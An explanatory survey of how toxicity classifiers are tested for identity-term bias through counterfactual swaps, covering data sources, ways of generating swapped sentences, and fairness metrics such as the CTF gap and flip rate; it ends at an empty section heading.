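# Testing text classifiers for fairness by swapping identity terms, and whether robustness training improves group fairness

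## Why toxicity classifiers react to identity words

Toxicity classifiers estimate how likely a piece of text is to be abusive. News sites, forums and social networks use them to decide which comments to delete, hide or send to a human moderator. Many react to identity terms, the words and phrases that name a social group, even when the surrounding text isn't hostile. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reported that a neural network they had trained on Wikipedia comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability.

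Researchers look for this fault in two ways. In a swap test, they replace one identity term with another, as in the pair above, and check whether the prediction changes. In a group comparison, they check whether the classifier makes more mistakes on comments that mention some groups than on comments that mention others. Researchers have also developed many training methods meant to remove the fault. A good number come from research on robustness, which tries to keep a model's behaviour steady when its inputs change.

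The same model also scored religious identities differently, giving 0.46 to "Some people are Muslim", 0.28 when the last word was "Jewish" and 0.04 when it was "Christian". In *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues trained a similar network at Carleton College and found similar gaps, with scores of 0.99 for "gay", 0.47 for "black", 0.03 for "straight" and 0.02 for "Christian".

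### Where the association comes from

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the effect to the training data. They worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company that builds moderation tools, and their early models had given high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay", they found, occurred in 3% of the toxic comments in their data but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Bayes' rule then gives a rough figure for how often a comment with the word in it was toxic:

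P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

That is six times the overall rate. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice, while "heterosexual" was slightly less common.

Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its average error on the training comments, and treating a word with a 58% toxicity rate as a sign of toxicity helps a great deal. In principle, a neural network can learn that "gay" is an insult in one sentence and a plain description in the next, but only if the training data contain enough harmless uses for this shortcut to cause many errors. Dixon and colleagues argue that there were too few. Length probably made the problem worse. Toxic comments in the Wikipedia data tended to be short, so a four-word sentence containing "gay" resembles them in both length and vocabulary, regardless of its meaning.

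The link between "gay" and toxicity in the data is a spurious correlation, meaning a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but should not guide predictions. *UNMASK* (2026) uses the criterion that such patterns appear consistently across examples but are not logically necessary for the task. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, add a practical reason for distrust. The mention of a racial minority may predict toxicity very well on a white supremacist forum but much less well on a forum that welcomes minorities. A classifier that relies on the mention will therefore make errors when it moves from one forum to the other.

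### Scores, thresholds and errors

A toxicity classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it picks a threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. With the threshold at 0.5, Garg and colleagues' model flags "Some people are gay" but not "Some people are Muslim". At 0.4 it flags both.

At a given threshold, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts that it correctly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Lowering the threshold never reduces FPR or TPR, so an operator who lowers it to catch more abuse usually also flags more harmless comments.

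AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text gets a lower score than a randomly chosen harmful one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0, and random scores give 0.5.

The model that scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 had an AUC of about 0.96 on ordinary Wikipedia comments. Errors like this barely affect AUC because few comments contain the word. On the frequencies above, only about 0.23% of harmless comments contain "gay". If a model ranked every one of those above every toxic comment in the data, its AUC would drop by only about 0.002. A developer who watches only overall performance will miss this fault, so it needs its own tests.

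Dixon and colleagues proposed rebalancing the data. For each term that appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments, they added harmless passages containing it until the toxic share of its uses matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless (of 1,000 they checked, 99.5% were). They added 4,620 passages in total, equal to less than 4% of the 127,820 training comments. For a control model, they added 4,620 randomly chosen article passages instead.

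They then ran the models on 77,000 sentences built from templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", half of them toxic, and added up how far the false positive rate for each identity term was from the overall rate. Compared with the original model, this sum fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. The corresponding sum for false negatives fell by 16%. AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

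The repair took little work, but most of the variation in false positive rates remained. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) later compared versions of Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service, from before and after it adopted the method. The newer version did better for most groups on real comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most data, but much less changed across comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added no harmless text for the groups that saw no improvement, which included black and Asian people.

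### The Wikipedia and Civil Comments data

Much of the research uses two collections of comments that Jigsaw had people label. The older one comes from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters marked a comment as toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. Garg and colleagues trained their model on a version with about 160,000 comments, which is public on the competition site Kaggle. Dixon and colleagues searched the Wikipedia data for 51 identity terms to find comments about particular groups.

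Civil Comments is larger and has better information about groups. According to Google's TensorFlow dataset catalogue, the comments come from a plug-in used by about 50 English-language news sites. The plug-in closed in 2017, and its comments from 2015 to 2017 were left in a public archive. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1.8 million of these comments for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the identities mentioned. Raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list, and did the same for sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. This picks up comments that a word search would miss, such as one about "same-sex marriage". The published toxicity value is the fraction of raters who considered the comment toxic, which researchers commonly turn into a yes-or-no label by majority.

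Here too the groups differ in how often comments about them are toxic:

| Comments mentioning | Share toxic |
|---|---|
| All comments | 8.0% |
| Female | 13.7% |
| Male | 15.0% |
| Transgender | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual | 22.8% |
| Homosexual | 28.4% |

In this dataset, mentioning almost any gender or sexuality, including heterosexuality, is associated with above-average toxicity, so the contrast is less one-sided than the gay/straight scores suggest.

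The identity labels record whom a comment is about, not who wrote it, so a classifier could treat comments about black people evenly while misjudging comments by black commenters. The toxicity labels also need caution, because an FPR counts disagreements with the raters. If raters are too quick to see toxicity in comments about some group, a classifier that copies them will look accurate. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics assume reliable labels and that this assumption does not always hold.

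### Who bears the errors

A false positive harms the person who wrote the comment, and a false negative harms the people the comment attacks. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) observes that the same system can disproportionately censor some writers and leave some readers without adequate protection from harassment. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) notes that people who write against racism are among those at risk of censorship, because they have to name the groups they are defending.

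The harm from a wrong score depends on how the site uses it. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site that deletes every comment scoring above a threshold, which makes it hard to discuss any subject that requires the word "gay". If moderators instead review comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" move to the front of the queue and may be published sooner, while other writers wait longer.

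*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using over five million queries. One test sent Google's text moderation service 400 texts about Jewish people, 200 toxic and 200 harmless. The service flagged 385 of them, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. The texts came from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written research dataset, so no real posts were removed. But a platform that removed everything the service flagged would have removed nearly all harmless discussion of this kind. Perspective API made the opposite error on the same dataset. Across all groups, it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75% of the harmful ones.

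Language models used as moderators also show signs of this fault. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, while Gemma-2-9B did not. One sentence tested on three small models, all released before 2025, is weak evidence of how common the error is today. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three specialised moderation models with a blocklist that rejects any text containing a listed sexual term. Such lists are known to suppress harmless writing by queer people, and the models' verdicts showed modest to moderate agreement with the list's (Cohen's kappa of 0.25 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

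### Three meanings of "robust"

Much of the work on training better classifiers promises robustness, and the word covers at least three different properties.

A classifier is robust to word substitution if its prediction does not change when someone replaces one word with another. Garg and colleagues take this idea from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, and treat identity swaps as a special case. Their measure, the counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap, is the average change in score over such swaps.

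Robustness to a change of domain means performing well on text from a new source, as when a classifier trained on Wikipedia discussions is applied to news comments. The mix of groups can also change while the source stays the same. For example, comments about Muslims may be rare in the training data, and a classifier robust to this kind of change would still perform well when they make up a larger share of the text, or all of it.

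Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying such changes, describe both kinds of shift in the same terms. Let each domain d (a website, or the comments about one group) have its own distribution of texts and labels, P_d. The training data and the test data are then two mixtures of these distributions, with different weights:

P(train) = Σ q_d P_d and P(test) = Σ r_d P_d

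When the domain changes, the test data come from domains whose training weight q_d was zero. A change of mix instead means that the test data come only from domains seen in training, but in different proportions, and the usual measure is performance on the worst-off group. Koh and colleagues formed 16 overlapping groups in their version of Civil Comments from eight identities and the two toxicity labels. A model with ordinary training classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst group.

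Improving one kind of robustness does not necessarily improve another. Koh and colleagues point to image classifiers that handle blurred or noisy pictures well but do poorly on pictures from a new dataset. Similarly, a text classifier could treat "gay" and "straight" alike in every sentence and still misclassify comments that use the slang of an unfamiliar forum.

There is a decent argument that a gain in any of the three should make a classifier's errors more equal across groups, bringing it closer to equalized odds, the standard under which TPR and FPR do not depend on whom a text is about. If a classifier wrongly flags comments about gay people because of the word "gay", breaking that link should bring the FPR for those comments down towards the rate for comments about everyone else. Adragna and colleagues make a similar argument about domains, reasoning that a model that performs equally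 well on forums with very different attitudes to a group cannot be relying much on the mention of that group.

Identity terms account for only some of the errors. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 928 wrongly flagged texts by hand and assigned each a cause where they could. Neutral sentences in which a group's name alone drove the score made up 27% of the causes for Microsoft's service and 6% for Perspective API. Other causes included slurs reclaimed by their targets, replies to hate speech, and dialect. Koh and colleagues suggest that comments about some groups may also be harder to judge, with more disagreement among raters. Such differences would leave error rates unequal even in a classifier that ignored identity terms.

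## How the swapped sentences are produced

A swap test is only as good as its counterfactual pairs. The two texts in a pair should differ in the group they mention and in nothing else. They should normally deserve the same label too, and asymmetric pairs, which don't, need separate treatment in the scoring. An invented sentence shows how hard this is:

> My sister is a Christian, and on Sundays she puts on her black coat and walks straight to church.

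A program that looks up identity words will find "sister", "Christian", "she", "her", "black" and "straight", even though "black" describes the coat and "straight" describes her route. It may miss "church", which reveals her religion but doesn't name a group. These errors can make the test results misleading. A classifier may change its score because the swapped sentence is gibberish, or keep its score because the swapped sentence still points to the original group.

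### Templates

The simplest method uses templates instead of real text. A researcher writes a sentence with a blank and a list of identity terms, and a program fills the blank with each term in turn. Because the researcher chooses where the blank goes, the program never swaps a word that isn't being used as an identity term, such as "black" in "a black coat."

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built the Equity Evaluation Corpus from eleven templates. Seven combine a person with an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The other four are neutral, such as "I saw ___ in the market". The person can be any of 60 fillers: 40 first names associated with African American or European American men and women, and 20 phrases like "my sister" and "my brother". Each emotional template takes 20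 emotion words, which gives

7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad had to correct some of the grammar by hand, for instance by changing "she" to "her" after a verb. Names were also hard to pair, because a name like "Ebony" has no obvious counterpart among European American names. They therefore compared average scores across whole sets of names, but compared phrases like "my mom" and "my dad" one to one.

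They ran the corpus on 219 entries to a 2018 competition on detecting emotion in tweets. The competitors knew there was a second test set but not where it came from. The corpus doesn't include correct answers, so the test depends entirely on the assumption that a sentence about a woman and the same sentence about a man express equally strong emotion. Of the 46 entries that predicted anger, 21 gave significantly higher scores to the sentences about women and 13 to those about men. The differences were small, averaging under 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), researchers still often use the corpus to test sentiment and toxicity classifiers.

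*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) also labels each test sentence as hateful or not. The researchers interviewed 21 staff of organisations that work on online hate, listed 59 abilities that a hate speech detector might need, and kept the 29 that they could test with clear-cut examples. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, and eleven contain harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Most of the 3,728 cases come from templates that a program fills with each of seven groups, so any two fillings of a template form a counterfactual pair.

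Because its sentences are labeled, HateCheck can expose a classifier that treats all groups alike but is wrong about all of them. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, got every neutral statement about a group right but caught only 7.9% of statements like "I hate" followed by a group's name. Two classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, correctly passed only 20.6% and 58.7% of neutral statements like "We are a group of" followed by a group's name. SiftNinja might have scored very well on a swap test alone, since a filter that flags almost nothing rarely changes its output when the group's name is swapped.

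The main weakness of templates is that they don't look much like what people write. HateCheck's cases, for example, average fewer than nine words. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier work in which small wording changes meant to preserve the templates' meaning considerably altered the measured bias. A low bias score on one set of templates is therefore weak evidence about ordinary comments.

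### Word lists applied to real text

The next step up starts from a real comment. A program looks for words on a list and replaces each with a partner, leaving everything else alone. This is cheap, and it keeps the length and style of real writing, but a lookup takes no account of grammar or meaning. Applied to the sentence about the sister, it can go wrong in at least six ways:

| Swap | Result | Fault |
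|---|---|---|
| black → Asian | "her Asian coat" | "Black" was a colour |
| straight → gay | "walks gay to church" | "Straight" was a direction |
| Christian → atheist | "a atheist" | Wrong article |
| she → he, her → him | "he puts on him black coat" | Wrong form of the pronoun |
| she → they | "they puts on" | Verb no longer agrees |
| Christian → Jew | "a Jew" who walks to church on Sundays | Religious cues left behind |

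Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) explain in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* that the pronoun error has no simple fix. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her coat" but to "him" in "I saw her", so any fixed rule gets one of the two wrong. Some earlier systems dropped "black" and "white" from the list of words to swap. This avoids changing the color of a coat by mistake, but it also means the test no longer covers two of the groups that matter most.

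Swapping one identity term can leave other cues to the original group in the sentence, and these are harder to spot than grammatical errors because the sentence still reads correctly. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, gives the example of "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church", where replacing only "Christ" with "Vishnu" leaves the statue in a church. Lohia therefore swaps several words together. The program finds every listed word in a text and changes them one at a time and in combination, so "Christian" and "church" can become "Jew" and "synagogue". A cue such as "Sundays" would remain unless the list also covered days of the week.

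A text with n listed words, each with one replacement, has 2ⁿ − 1 altered copies, so the number grows quickly with n. The sentence "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too" has four listed words and therefore 15 altered copies. Lohia uses a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to separate the two clauses. Swaps are then combined only within each clause, which leaves six copies. A grammar checker and language models then remove unrealistic copies.

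In 3.11% of texts from Jigsaw's toxicity data, at least one single-word swap changed the label given by a simple classifier. With multi-word swaps the figure rose to 4.38%, and for racial terms it rose from 4.47% to 6.83%. The rates could hardly have fallen, because the multi-word copies include all the single-word ones, but Lohia takes the increase as a sign that the method finds more unfairness. Some of the extra changes may also come from bad pairs in his lists, which replace "god" with "devil", "losers" with "winners" and "treatment" with "no-treatment". A further variant also swaps words that strongly influence the prediction, which turns "a polite white man" into "a rude black man". A sentiment classifier should score those two phrases differently, so the difference is not evidence of unfairness.

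### A trained rewriter

Qian and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, replaced the word list with a model that learned from human rewrites. They hired 524 crowd workers to produce PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 pairs. One worker marked the words in a passage that indicated gender, race or age, another recorded which group each word referred to, and a third rewrote the passage to refer to a different group, with as few changes as possible. About 70% of the rewrites concern gender.

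The perturber is a language model with 406 million parameters, trained on the pairs in PANDA. It takes a passage, a word from that passage and a target group, and rewrites the whole passage. Given the word "sister" and the target "man", it should also change "she" and "her" but leave unrelated words such as "coat" unchanged. It can't be relied on to change "Christian" to "Jew", because PANDA does not cover religion.

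The perturber's rewrites were closer to the human ones than those of two rule-based tools. It scored 86.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences, while the tools scored 80.6 and 72.3. When given "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", one tool changed "her friends cheek" to "him friends cheek" and the other changed nothing.

Similarity to human rewrites is only reassuring if those are good, so experts checked samples of both. Two experts examined each text, and a fault counted if either of them noted it:

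| Fault | Human rewrites (300 texts) | Perturber (200 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a known fact | 44.7% | 28.5% |
| Incomplete or incorrect swap | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Unsuitable word chosen for swapping | 18.7% | 24.5% |
| Typos or unnatural wording | 18.0% | 11.5% |
| Wrongly left unchanged | 3.7% | 19.5% |

Many of these faults do little harm. Changing "Queen Victoria" to "King Victor" introduces a factual error, but it shouldn't affect whether a comment is toxic. Other factual errors are worse. Qian and colleagues removed 43 examples from PANDA after finding rewrites such as "cherokee supremacy" for "white supremacy".

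The last row of the table matters most for a swap test because when the rewriter returns a text unchanged, the classifier scores two identical texts the same, and the pair counts as evidence of fairness. A rewriter that leaves a fifth of its inputs unchanged will make every classifier look fairer than it is.

Qian and colleagues also used the perturber to rewrite the text used to train RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. With 160 GB of text, the share of statistical tests that found a stereotyped association fell from 60.0% to 36.7%. Other measures gave different results. On the HolisticBias benchmark, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same sentence with different group descriptions, significant differences became less common for gender (from 40.6% to 35.7%) but more common for age (from 36.4% to 41.7%). Average performance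 on six standard language tasks hardly changed, at 84.65 against 84.29.

They then adapted both models to particular classification tasks and counted how often a prediction changed when the perturber rewrote the input:

| Model (160 GB) | Task data unchanged | Task data rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 4.66% | 3.23% |
| FairBERTa | 3.57% | 3.19% |

Rewriting only the much smaller task datasets lowered RoBERTa's rate to 3.23%, compared with 3.57% from retraining the whole model on rewritten text. Doing both added almost nothing. The same perturber made both the training changes and the test, so a model may have learned to ignore that perturber's particular edits rather than group membership in general. None of the tasks was toxicity detection. Qian and colleagues urge caution about using the measure for hate speech, because under some definitions a hateful text about women stops being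 hateful when it is rewritten to be about men.

### Rewriting by a large language model

A large language model can rewrite text without a dataset like PANDA. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters. They gave it a few example rewrites, followed by a comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". The model returned up to 16 versions. One changed headscarves to yarmulkes and the "Muslim woman" to a "Jewish man", changes that an ordinary list of religious terms would not have produced together.

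The model is told to remove a group from the sentence and can replace it with anything that fits. For example, it changed "Some people are born transgender" to "Some people are born left-handed". This swap is looser than "gay" for "straight", and it tests whether mentioning the group at all raises the classifier's score.

Fryer and colleagues compared four methods on 200 harmless Civil Comments texts about Islam. Three of them rated the results without knowing which method had produced each one. A good copy had to read fluently, contain no reference to Islam, deserve the original label and stay reasonably close to the original meaning. They then scored the good pairs with Perspective API:

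| Method | Good copies | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Replacing them with Christian terms | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Polyjuice, an earlier text generator | 10.5% | Too few to measure |
| Large language model | 62.3% | −0.15 |

The word list produced better copies than the language model the paper proposes, but its task was easy because most Islamic terms have a Christian equivalent. On a sample of 20 comments about transgender people, only 35% of the word list's copies were good, about the same as the language model's 36.4% on a larger sample. Fryer and colleagues point out that English speakers usually name only the minority. People write "athletes" and "transgender athletes", so "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender people to mind.

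Swapping Islam for Christianity lowered the scores about half as much as removing religion did. One explanation, which Fryer and colleagues favour, is that Perspective scored any mention of religion as somewhat toxic, an effect that a swap between two religions would not reveal. But each average covers only the comments on which that method succeeded, and deletion succeeded mainly on easy ones, so the choice of comments may explain part of the difference. On a smaller sample about sexuality, the order reversed, and scores fell by 0.28 with the word list (10 pairs) and 0.25 with the language model (48 pairs).

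In more recent generators, the model also writes the original sentence. In BTC-SAM, Kardkovács and colleagues give the model only a type of bias and the groups to compare. It lists stereotypes about each group, writes sentences around them, swaps the group and then paraphrases. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar approach to produce prompts for chat models, starting from 1,508 combinations of a topic and two groups.

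Using a language model to write the sentences avoids the stiffness of templates but introduces problems of its own. Between 78% and 93% of BTC-SAM's initial sentences were positive, so Kardkovács and colleagues had to ask for negative versions explicitly. They also told the model not to change the group when it paraphrased, yet one of their examples turns "the Asian engineer" into "the Eastern technician". They criticise an earlier, crowdsourced dataset for a sentence about Asians having "slanted eyes", which makes no sense once "White" replaces "Asian", but their own system also generated "slanted eyes" as a stereotype for Asians.

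### Filtering out bad pairs

Human review remains the most direct way to filter test sentences. Five annotators judged each of HateCheck's original 3,901 cases, and fewer than four agreed with the intended label on 22 of them. Röttger and colleagues removed every case built from the same templates as those 22, for a total of 173 removed cases. Deleting only the 22 would have left some groups with fewer test sentences than others.

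Automatic filters take less work than human review. Fryer and colleagues kept a rewrite only if it scored above 0.5 for similarity to the original, both in wording and in meaning, and if a small classifier detected no remaining reference to the group. The filter then ranked the remaining versions and selected the top one, which was often a poor choice. In a larger test across four groups, 200 of its first choices failed human review, and for 105 of those one reviewer found a usable version further down the ranking.

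*GPT-HateCheck* (2024) filters sentences with an entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another. A sentence that negates hate, such as "No ___ deserves to die", has to pass two checks. The model first checks that the sentence contains a negation. A program then deletes the negating words, and the model checks that the remaining text is hateful towards the intended group. This method uses one language classifier to prepare a test for another. If the filter has learned to associate "gay" with hate, it may throw out the harmless sentences that would reveal the same fault in the classifier being tested.

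Some swaps require knowledge of the subject. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assign urgency to emergency patients, does not swap gender in 22 case descriptions that involve pregnancy, prostate complaints or other conditions tied to sex. Its main test changes both the patient's gender and first name, so the audit also runs separate tests on two models to find out which change matters. Such tests seem worthwhile whenever swaps involve names. As *Position* (2026) observes, generative models routinely infer identity from names and hobbies, so a copy can still indicate the original group after every explicit identity term is gone.

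### Which groups and languages get a test

The test cannot detect unfair treatment of a group that is missing from the word list. HateCheck's seven groups are women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. It can compare "gay" with "Muslim" but not with "straight", the comparison that first drew attention to the problem. PANDA takes its racial categories from the US census, which counts people of Arab descent as white. Lohia took some of his racial terms from an older census dataset, including "amer-indian-eskimo" and "asian-pac-islander", which hardly anyone would write in a comment.

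One way to widen a list is to let a program extend it. Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, started with ten pairs such as "man" and "woman" and used word embeddings, which represent words as points in space so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. For each pair, the program takes the ten nearest neighbours of each word and forms all 100 combinations. It then finds the 500 nearest neighbours of both words in a combination and keeps the pair if the two sets overlap enough:

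|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.25

Searching for words that occur in contexts similar to those of "man" and "woman" yields sensible pairs like "father" and "mother", but also "guy" and "wife", and "boy" and "person". Such words aren't necessarily counterparts, so someone still has to check the list.

Coverage is thinner outside English. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (2022) translated the templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus into Spanish and Arabic. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, and native-speaking experts wrote its 36,582 cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). *Multilingual HateCheck* leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent of the English ones. Reclaimed slurs were among the hardest tests in the English version, where none of the four classifiers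 got more than 39.5% of those cases right.

Swapping is also harder in languages that mark gender more widely than English does. Qian and colleagues give the example of Italian, in which a male teacher is a "maestro" and a female teacher a "maestra". Articles and adjectives have to change as well, so a swap that changes one word in English can require changes throughout an Italian sentence.

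## How a change in prediction is scored

After building the counterfactual pairs, the tester runs the classifier on both texts in each pair and summarizes the differences in its predictions as a number. Testers can calculate this number in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two classifiers is rated fairer.

### The counterfactual token fairness gap

The CTF gap of Garg and colleagues is the average size of the change. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a text x, and let Φ(x) be the set of copies of x with the identity term swapped. For one text,

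CTF gap(x) = (1 / |Φ(x)|) Σ |f(x) − f(x′)|, summed over every copy x′ in Φ(x).

The gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that have at least one copy. Texts without an identity term drop out.

Take the network that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. With its scores for the other four versions, which are in the table below, the gap for that sentence is

(0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.78.

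With a threshold of 0.5, all four swaps also turn the prediction from toxic to harmless. The other sentences work out as follows:

| "Some people are ..." | Score | CTF gap | Swaps that change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.780 | 4 of 4 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.420 | 1 of 4 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.405 | 1 of 4 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.390 | 1 of 4 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.345 | 1 of 4 |

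The average of the five gaps is 0.47. "Some people are straight" has a large gap even though its own score is fine, because the scores of its copies are wrong. A large gap therefore shows that a pair contains a wrong score, but not which text has it.

Averaging can also hide a severe fault. Garg and colleagues used 50 identity terms, which form 1,225 pairs. If a classifier scored a sentence at 0.98 with "gay" and at 0.02 with any of the other 49 terms, only 4% of the pairs would show a difference, and the average gap would be 0.04. Their formal definition of counterfactual fairness is stricter than their metric because it requires the score change from every swap to stay within a chosen tolerance. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, recommend reporting results for each group separately, because an average dilutes a problem that affects only a few groups.

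Similar-sounding measures in other papers may not be comparable. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) averages the scores of the copies before comparing them with the original. For example, "Some people are Jewish" scores 0.28, its Muslim copy 0.46 and its Christian copy 0.04. The CTF gap is (0.18 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.21. The two copies average 0.25, so the paper's measure gives only 0.03, because the rise and the fall mostly cancel out.

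*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) uses the name CTF for a sum of differences between logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which magnifies differences in p near 0 and 1. In the example above, swapping "straight" for "Christian" changes the score by 0.02 and swapping "Muslim" for "Jewish" changes it by 0.18, but in logits the changes are nearly the same size, at 0.71 and 0.78.

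### Counting flips

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted label changes:

flip rate = (number of pairs with ŷ(x) ≠ ŷ(x′)) / (number of pairs),

where ŷ is the label after applying the threshold. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, use it to audit language models that make clinical decisions, counting how often an action changes when only the description of the patient's demographic group does.

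A flip is easy to interpret, since on many sites it decides whether a post stays up. But the number of flips depends on the threshold. Of the ten pairs among the five sentences above, four flip at a threshold of 0.5 and six at 0.4, where "Some people are Muslim" also counts as toxic. The count also misses differences that don't cross the threshold. Czarnowska and colleagues found that every swap-based measure in their survey used probabilities, whereas 13 of the 16 group metrics used predicted labels. They suggest reporting at least one measure of each kind. That seems sensible here too, because the CTF gap detects small shifts and the flip rate shows whether they affect decisions.

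Neither measure shows the direction of a change. A classifier that always scores the Muslim version higher than the Christian one can have the same gap as a classifier that does the reverse. For flips, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this by calculating separate rates for texts that started out negative and texts that started out positive. Running each of the ten pairs in both directions gives 20 swaps. All four swaps that start from the flagged sentence remove the flag, so the negative switch rate is 100%. Four of the 16 swaps that start from an unflagged sentence add a flag, so the positive switch rate is 25%.

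For scores, the equivalent is to average f(x′) − f(x) without taking the absolute value, for one pair of terms at a time. This shows which term the classifier treats worse, but large changes in opposite directions can cancel to zero, so the average works better alongside the CTF gap than in place of it.

### Spread over many substitutes

*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, by Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google, measures how widely the scores vary when many different names fill the same position. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, each comment containing "he", "she" or a similar pronoun, and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. They defined four measures:

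- Score sensitivity is the average signed change in score when one particular name replaces the pronoun.
- Score deviation is the standard deviation of a sentence's scores across all the names, averaged over sentences.
- Score range is the highest score minus the lowest, again averaged over sentences.
- Label distance compares the set A of comments flagged before the change with the set B flagged after it, using 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, and averages over names.

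Unlike the flip rate, label distance ignores comments that the classifier never flags. If the classifier flags 100 of 1,000 comments before a swap and 100 after, with 90 in common, then 20 labels have changed. The flip rate is 2%, but the label distance is 1 − 90/110, or about 18%. Label distance is more informative when toxic comments are rare.

The toxicity model tested had a score range of 0.10 to 0.12, depending on the source, and a score deviation of about 0.02. Some names raised the average toxicity score by more than 0.03, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Although these shifts are modest, the label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40 across thresholds. Toxicity scores that were already high tended to change less (a correlation of −0.48), so the result of a swap test depends partly on how many blatantly abusive comments it includes.

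*When to Invoke* (2026) proposes two further indicators for language models, Sentence Fairness Variance and Entity Fairness Dispersion.

### Two measures, two rankings

The choice of measure can decide which classifier looks fairer. One of the classifiers that Garg and colleagues trained was "blind": it saw the same placeholder in place of every identity term on a list. The list included "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" but not "Christian". The blind classifier gave the first four sentences 0.61 each and "Some people are Christian" 0.16. Starting from the sentence about Christians, it compares with the ordinary classifier as follows:

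| Measure | Ordinary | Blind | Fairer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF gap | 0.405 | 0.450 | Ordinary |
| Labels changed at 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Ordinary |
| Score range | 0.96 | 0.45 | Blind |
| Score deviation | 0.35 | 0.18 | Blind |

The CTF gap measures how far the copies' scores are from the original text's score, and the blind classifier scores all four copies far from the original. The score range compares all five versions with each other, so it reflects the very large difference between the ordinary classifier's scores for "gay" and "straight", neither of which is in the original.

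If each of the five sentences serves as the original in turn, the blind classifier also has the smaller CTF gap, at 0.18 compared with 0.47. Each classifier then flips on four of the ten pairs. A test set mainly of comments about Christians could therefore rank the classifiers differently from one that covers the groups evenly.

### Gradients instead of swaps

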